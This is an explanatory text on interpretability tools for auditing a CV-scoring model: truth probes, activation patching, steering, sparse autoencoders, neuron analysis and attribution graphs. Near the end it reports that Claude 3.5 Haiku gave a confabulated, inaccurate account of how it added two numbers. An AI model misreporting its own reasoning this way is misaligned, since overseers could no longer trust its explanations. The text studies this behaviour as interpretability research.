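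Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised truth directions coexist. One probe trained on all their datasets together did about as well on each, including sycophantic lying, as the best specialised probe. They also show that perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate concepts. For example, the probes $w_A = (1, 5, 0)$ and $w_B = (1, -5, 0)$ point in nearly opposite directions, but they will rank texts almost identically if the second coordinate of the model's activations hardly varies between texts. A similarity measure that accounts for how much activations vary along each direction explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. These results favour the view that a general direction exists, but finding it took examples of every kind of lie in the test, which an assessor may not have.

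Some probing failures come from the model's representation rather than the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish, and fitted new probes to the altered texts. On simple statements, AUROC began at 0.96 or more in Llama 3.1 8B and fell as the wording became less like ordinary training text. The other model families they tested showed the same trend. An audit that probes the hiring model might thus be least accurate for applicants who write unusual English.

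### Patching, ablation and steering

Even a probe that works on every CV shows only that the activations contain the information. Suppose that, in the three-number example, everything after the probed layer depends only on the second number. Moving an activation along $\theta = (3, 0, -1)$ would then leave the output unchanged, although the probe detects parents perfectly. The model may have computed the information for some other purpose, or may carry it along from the text. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it in the activations and checking whether the output changes.

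**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and saved the activations. They then repeatedly ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", each time replacing the activation at one position and layer with the saved one, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing the activation had a large effect at three groups of positions: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt.

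A large effect shows that some difference between the two texts passes through the patched location, but not which difference. A patch at the city's name probably works just because the model then processes a statement about Toronto. At the end of the prompt, the activation already encodes the word "true". Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement. A patch with no effect doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the information may also reach the output through other positions.

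**Ablation** removes a component or a direction, such as a gender direction in an audit for discrimination. To remove $\theta$, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot \theta}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta.$$

For the new CV, $h \cdot \theta = 9$ and $\theta \cdot \theta = 10$, so $h' = (3, 4, 0) - 0.9\,(3, 0, -1) = (0.3, 4, 0.9)$. Its probe score is −6, lower than the −5 of the average CV without children, so $h'$ does not represent a neutral CV. Setting the part along $\theta$ to its average value instead gives (2.1, 4, 0.3), which scores 0 and makes a fairer test.

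If the hiring score rises after this change, the model was probably relying on something along $\theta$, though this could be a property that tends to accompany parenthood. If the score stays the same, the model may still represent the concept along other directions. Ying and colleagues fitted a truth probe, removed its direction, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified truth well across the datasets. Removing any one of them would have left the other four in place. The score may also stay the same because later components compensate for the removal.

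**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha\theta$. With $\alpha = 1$, it turns the average CV without children into the average CV with them. Marks and Tegmark steered false statements towards truth and measured the result with

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

where $D$ is the average probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. Success shows that the model can respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the model normally responds to it, because steering may create a state that no ordinary text produces.

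### How often readable and used information differ

Marks and Tegmark's results show that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. They trained probes on statements about cities, then used the resulting directions to steer LLaMA-2-13B on statements about Spanish words. The direction from logistic regression had an effect of 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap nearly vanished (0.55 and 0.58). A difference-of-means direction trained only to tell probable from improbable text had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, although it classified truth poorly overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability are closely correlated among the Spanish statements.

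*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A linear direction recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but steering along it produced no truthful answer in 1,000 trials at any dose. By the $3/n$ rule for events that never occur in $n$ trials, the rate of truthful answers at each dose is at most about 0.3%. The model also never answered truthfully in these trials without steering, so the experiment could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

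The direction from which a concept is easiest to read may be the wrong one to steer. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with their truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to plausible wrong ones. The specialised directions strengthened this preference on average (+0.05 in log-probability), while the general direction, which reads truth across all the datasets, weakened it (−0.07). They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones influence the output. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions.

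*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. Ablating the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's true-or-false answers. When the features were chosen by how active they were as well as how well they matched, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, activations in the middle layers influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the hiring model doesn't use information about children.

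### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention is informative about a model's ordinary behaviour only if the altered activations resemble ones that occur naturally. Combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose that all natural activations lie within distance 1 of the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is at distance 1.41. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common techniques, including adding a difference of means, and all three produced activations outside the natural distribution. Larger doses move activations further outside it. Steering the CV at (1, 2, 1) with $\alpha = 5$ gives (16, 2, −4), although no number in the training CVs exceeded 5.

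Some of these departures are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate connections that ordinary text never does, and the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell the difference. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on them. When they searched for the most effective direction to swap between runs on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful swaps relied on the planted pathways.

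Checking that the altered activation lies close to natural ones did not help. These distance checks had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 on the same task, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 or more, but only if the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges.

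The problem may be less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, though Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search. This check could have missed pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures are only partly reassuring.

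### Side effects on other abilities

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the chosen concept. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when researchers asked for the trait in the prompt. The damage depends on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. One method lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge exam by 16 points because it also altered neutral text that needed no correction. Another stayed within about 3 points of the original model's score.

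The side effects of steering are hard to predict from the steering directions alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of the effects, although a method designed to forecast them did better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) used eleven measures of side effects on two small Gemma models from Google. No steering method offered a clearly better trade-off than an instruction in the prompt, though weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities.

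A side effect of steering can look like discrimination. If steering towards "has children" lowers an applicant's score from 7 to 5, the model may be penalising parents, or the steering may have made it worse at reading CVs. Steering by the same amount in several random directions would show how far scores fall regardless of the concept. The assessor should also check that the steered model still ranks accountants with relevant experience above those without it.

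## Finding a model's concepts without choosing them in advance

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. An assessor who trains one to detect "has children" won't learn that the hiring model also lowers the scores of applicants who mention a stammer. To discover influences like this, the assessor needs to get a list of the model's concepts from the model itself. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to do this by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. In autumn 2026, several of them went back to studying the model's own neurons.

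### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons were the obvious place to start, because each one is a separate number that the model already computes. But many seemed to have no single meaning, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

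The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer fits in extra concepts by storing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, but the model has to represent three facts about a CV. It can give each fact its own direction, spaced at equal angles:

- career gap: (0.87, 0.5)
- speaks Portuguese: (−0.87, 0.5)
- audit experience: (0, −1)

The second number is 0.5 for both a career gap and Portuguese, so someone who studied it alone would find a unit that responds to two unrelated facts. A later layer can still recover the facts by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero. For a CV with only a career gap, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0.

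The readings become less accurate when several facts apply at once. A Portuguese speaker with a career gap has the activation (0, 1), the sum of the two directions, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right facts at half strength. If all three facts apply, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and the CV looks the same as one with none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored concepts apply to any one text. Directions can overlap much less in real models, which use many more numbers per position. Google's small Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304, and two random directions with that many numbers typically have an overlap (the dot product of directions of length 1) of about 0.02 in size, compared with 0.5 here.

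### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, the task is to recover the directions from activations alone, without knowing what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ with one strength per feature:

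$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both tables to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

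averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and an autoencoder has learned the three directions above. For the CV with only a career gap, the encoder gives $z = (1, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns (0.87, 0.5) exactly, so the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Some versions of the autoencoder replace the penalty with a fixed rule. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a strength must exceed.

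The features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature and asked for a short description. A separate copy of the model then read the description and 100 new texts, 50 of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

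In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to a one-layer transformer. They broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic later extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers cautioned in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, that a model can represent lying without lying, which matters for any audit.

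### Features that depend on the dictionary

The loss rewards short descriptions of activations, which need not match the units the model uses. In the earlier example, the Portuguese speaker with a career gap has the activation (0, 1). Two separate features at full strength reproduce it perfectly at a loss of 0.2, while a single feature that points along (0, 1) does so at a loss of 0.1. If these two facts often occurred together in the training texts, training would favour a combined feature, even though the model stores the facts separately.

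A larger dictionary has room for more of these special cases. A general feature may split into several narrow ones. It may also remain but stop responding to some of its examples because a narrower feature now covers them, which Chanin and colleagues, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, call absorption. For example, a feature that seems to represent "professional qualification" might not activate for chartered accountants because a separate "chartered accountant" feature already includes the qualification in its direction. An assessor who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the qualification.

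The features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. A feature that appears in only one run could still correspond to something real, but the dictionary can't be the model's list of concepts if a new random start replaces most of it.

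Practical tests have been discouraging too. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Methodological disaster zone*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, collects complaints that training these autoencoders relies more on judgment than on established methods, and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

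These comparisons use concepts that researchers had already chosen and labelled, which is the task probes are designed for. They don't measure how well an autoencoder finds a concept that nobody had in mind, but they leave little reason to keep using the autoencoder once the concept has been found. If an autoencoder feature first suggests to an assessor that stammering matters, a probe trained on labelled CVs will probably detect it better than that feature does.

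### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first built artificial activations from known features, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combining about 20 of them for each activation. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 features.

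When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoders captured about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. A direction counted as found if a feature had an overlap of more than 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while the fourth autoencoder, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, where some directions were far more common than others, all four captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common, whereas an audit for discrimination often concerns a characteristic that appears in few CVs.

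Nobody knows the true directions in a real model's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. All had 73,728 features and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A "frozen decoder" kept its directions at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen decoder" could change its directions, but each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A "frozen encoder" kept the random patterns to which each feature responded, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

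The table gives two of the measures. Reconstruction is the share of variation captured. Editing tests whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, a successful swap would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken in Paris would still be French.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction (JumpReLU) | Editing (BatchTopK) |
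|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The labels of the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one, and some were abstract, such as words for kindness and other positive traits in people. On a test of how well a single feature picks out a concept such as sentiment, the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

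The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its random start can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start (because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). That is about thirty times the typical overlap between random directions in this model, so training could still turn these features considerably towards real ones. When only the decoder was frozen, the encoder was still trained and could learn when each feature should respond. Freezing the encoder prevented this, and only about 30% of the resulting features had labels that scored above 0.7.

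The experiment does show that a readable label is weak evidence. Sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even from a transformer with random, untrained weights, perhaps because random weights largely preserve the structure of the text. An assessor given a neatly labelled feature should therefore ask how a partly random autoencoder scored on the same test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against the method. They did not test related tools such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

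### Concepts stored as curves

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength. Dan Balsam, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses the limits of this in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that it suits a concept that is more or less present, but fits poorly with one whose values have an order or a cycle. His example is the days of the week, which he says models arrange in a circle. A model can then move from one day to the next by turning the circle, instead of storing a separate rule for each step.

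Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the seven days are evenly spaced around it, with Monday at (1, 0) and Friday at about (−0.90, −0.43). Steering in a straight line from Monday towards Friday passes through a midpoint of about (0.05, −0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and not near any day. Balsam thinks this explains why weak steering often does nothing and strong steering often produces gibberish. That would be another case of an intervention putting a model in a state it never reaches by itself. Goodfire reports much better results when it steers along the curve.

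An autoencoder trained on such a circle may split it into seven features, one per day. Each would have an accurate label, but a researcher who read the labels one at a time would miss that the days form a cycle. If the hiring model stored applicants' ages along a curve, the dictionary might contain "recent graduate" and "close to retirement" as unrelated entries, and ablating one of them would not remove the model's information about age.

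To address this, Goodfire proposes the block-sparse featurizer, which still allows only a few features to be active but gives each one a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. In image models, one such feature covered a rabbit, with the ears and face in different regions of the space those numbers define. Balsam regards this as an extension of the older view that concepts are directions, because a straight-line probe can still read concepts that lie on a curve. For instance, a probe can detect "Monday" even though the days of the week lie on a circle. The circle does affect what a list of separate features leaves out and the effects of steering.

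### What the method is still good for

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate its own models, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers start from transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly, look at which features were active, and pick out those that suggest a more general tendency, such as distress or evaluation awareness. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts. Many of the criticisms above matter less when a feature is used only as a lead for further investigation. Suppose the assessor compares CVs that received surprisingly low scores with similar ones that did not, and finds that a feature labelled "speech difficulties" is more active on the low-scoring ones. The assessor can edit the CVs to test whether signs of speech difficulties lower the score, and the result doesn't depend on whether another training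 run would have produced the same feature.

The main practical obstacle is the volume of output. An autoencoder lists the active features at every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to reduce this by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. An example they gave was a wrong answer to a puzzle about the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The token-level features of Qwen 2.5 7B mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

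The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used them to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, which often include specific phrases. Averaging makes a transcript easier to survey but loses detail that may matter. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

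### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous, withdrew the old interpretation of it. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly ordinary generalisation. The neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description therefore fits cases that nobody would expect from "cats and cars", though it is less obvious how it covers cat legs. A revision of 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

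Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, attributes most such cases to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, so any mixtures caused by lack of room should have remained. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original model had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new one.

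In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, by its most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the result depends far more on how he judges a neuron's meaning than on which neurons were sampled.

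In the newer Qwen3-32B, a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as one "pole". Cammarata preliminarily estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

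According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. He also thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and calls the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, is more impressed but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two percentages come from different models, and even the 70% for GPT-2 XL reflects new tools and a different criterion as well as any change in understanding.

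Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. A more useful question for an assessor is whether a short description of a neuron lets someone predict what it does. Cammarata and four colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy and similar to the one on which partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.88.

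Other results from Tigges and colleagues are harder to dismiss. After they removed a neuron's strong activations, substituting values that a model had guessed from the neuron's description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

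In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two otherwise unrelated kinds of prompt, about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

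Neurons have a clear advantage over autoencoder features as audit evidence. A model's weights determine its neurons, so two assessors who examine the same model will examine the same neurons. Neurons also require no second network or labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

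Adjusting a single neuron can sometimes correct a model's mistake. Balsam describes a case in which models were asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight, and they consistently said yes. A Goodfire researcher traced this to a neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Strengthening its response corrected the answer, reportedly without side effects.

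Such successes concern a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Nanda also objects, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a different and dangerous role when it fires together with one for socks.

The same could happen in hiring. Neurons labelled "school calendar" and "part-time work" might together lower the scores of parents, though neither label mentions children. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations matter little in general, but they could still affect a small share of CVs while barely changing the average loss on ordinary text. Even a complete list of neurons would leave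 out the attention heads.

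## Tracing how a model computes an answer

A list of features or neurons doesn't show how they combine to produce an output. An assessor may know that the "career gap" and "school calendar" features were both active when the hiring model gave an applicant a 4, but not whether "career gap" lowered the score, or whether it did so through "school calendar". To find out, they need to identify the circuit that carried out the computation. Researchers first traced circuits by hand for one narrow task at a time. Since 2025 they have also had tools that draft a circuit for any single prompt.

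### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 points higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

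The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They ran each sentence a second time with three unrelated names, then copied one head's activation from that run into the original run, but only along the direct path from that head to the output. If the model's score for "Mary" fell relative to its score for "John", the head was helping to produce the answer. This variant of activation patching, called path patching, separates a head's direct contribution from its contribution through other heads.

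Three heads in the late layers, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, helped most. On average they gave 59% of their attention to Mary, and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

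Path patching into the name movers' queries then showed that they attend to Mary and not John because four earlier heads steer them away from John. Those four depend on still earlier heads that detect that John has occurred twice. The model therefore finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of Mary's lead. They call this measure faithfulness, but a circuit can score high on it and still omit much of what the model computes. When they disabled all the name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads did the copying instead.

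In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the scores of the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 points, nearly as much as Mary's original lead. The circuit also omits the neuron layers, although the model couldn't do the task once the researchers disabled every neuron layer after the first.

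Wang and colleagues could predict a failure even from this incomplete account. If the model detects a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a control sentence that mentioned John again lowered it to 0.4%. An assessor needs predictions like this for untested conditions, though they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

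### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes an Anthropic method that traces a model's computation on one prompt at a time and includes the neuron layers. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on the prompt, with arrows showing how much each contributed to the next.

First, the researchers replace the neuron layers with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at once. But it predicts what a neuron layer will output from what goes into it, so it can take that layer's place in the computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

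$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

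A model whose neuron layers are replaced with a transcoder only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the copy chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms, the differences between the neuron layers' actual outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also fix the attention shares and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way.

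With attention fixed, the features' contributions simply add up. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to a target feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to the target, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has strength 1 and a connection of 0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0, so 60% of the input comes from "Texas" and 15% from something nobody can interpret.

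Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts might become one group.

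The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. They usually reverse the strength of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these checks can't fail, because the procedure holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during their interventions, and typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A change in the model's answer is therefore better evidence than a change in another feature.

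### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. It could reach this answer by first working out that the state is Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

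When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. In the most informative test, they recorded the "California" features from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered Sacramento. If it had relied only on the shortcut, replacing the state would not have changed its answer.

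Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, especially when the replacement was not a US state. These results call for more caution, because a strong intervention can produce internal activity that never occurs when the model runs normally.

An assessor could use the same design to test whether a model infers from a career gap in a woman's CV that she has children. If the graph contains this step, the assessor could suppress the "has children" features and activate features recorded from a CV whose gap was for a training course. A higher score would suggest that the inference had affected the original score, provided that random interventions of the same strength did not also raise it.

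### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds two-digit numbers correctly, though not in the way people learn at school. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes:

- An approximate route combines "about 36" with "about 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- An exact route combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The two routes meet at the final answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

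Interventions support this separation between the exact and approximate routes. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the exact route but left the approximate one mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as though both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, whereas the same logic predicts 92, so the account doesn't explain every detail.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

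Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, which don't correspond to carrying. The reply is a confabulation, meaning a specific false claim in a generated explanation. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learns to add by a separate process that nobody demonstrated to it.

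Nobody could have detected this confabulation from the text, because the answer was right and the described method is valid. A justification for a hiring score could mislead in the same way. "Strong audit experience, but limited leadership" might be a sensible reading of the CV and still not describe how the model reached a 6.

### What the graphs leave out

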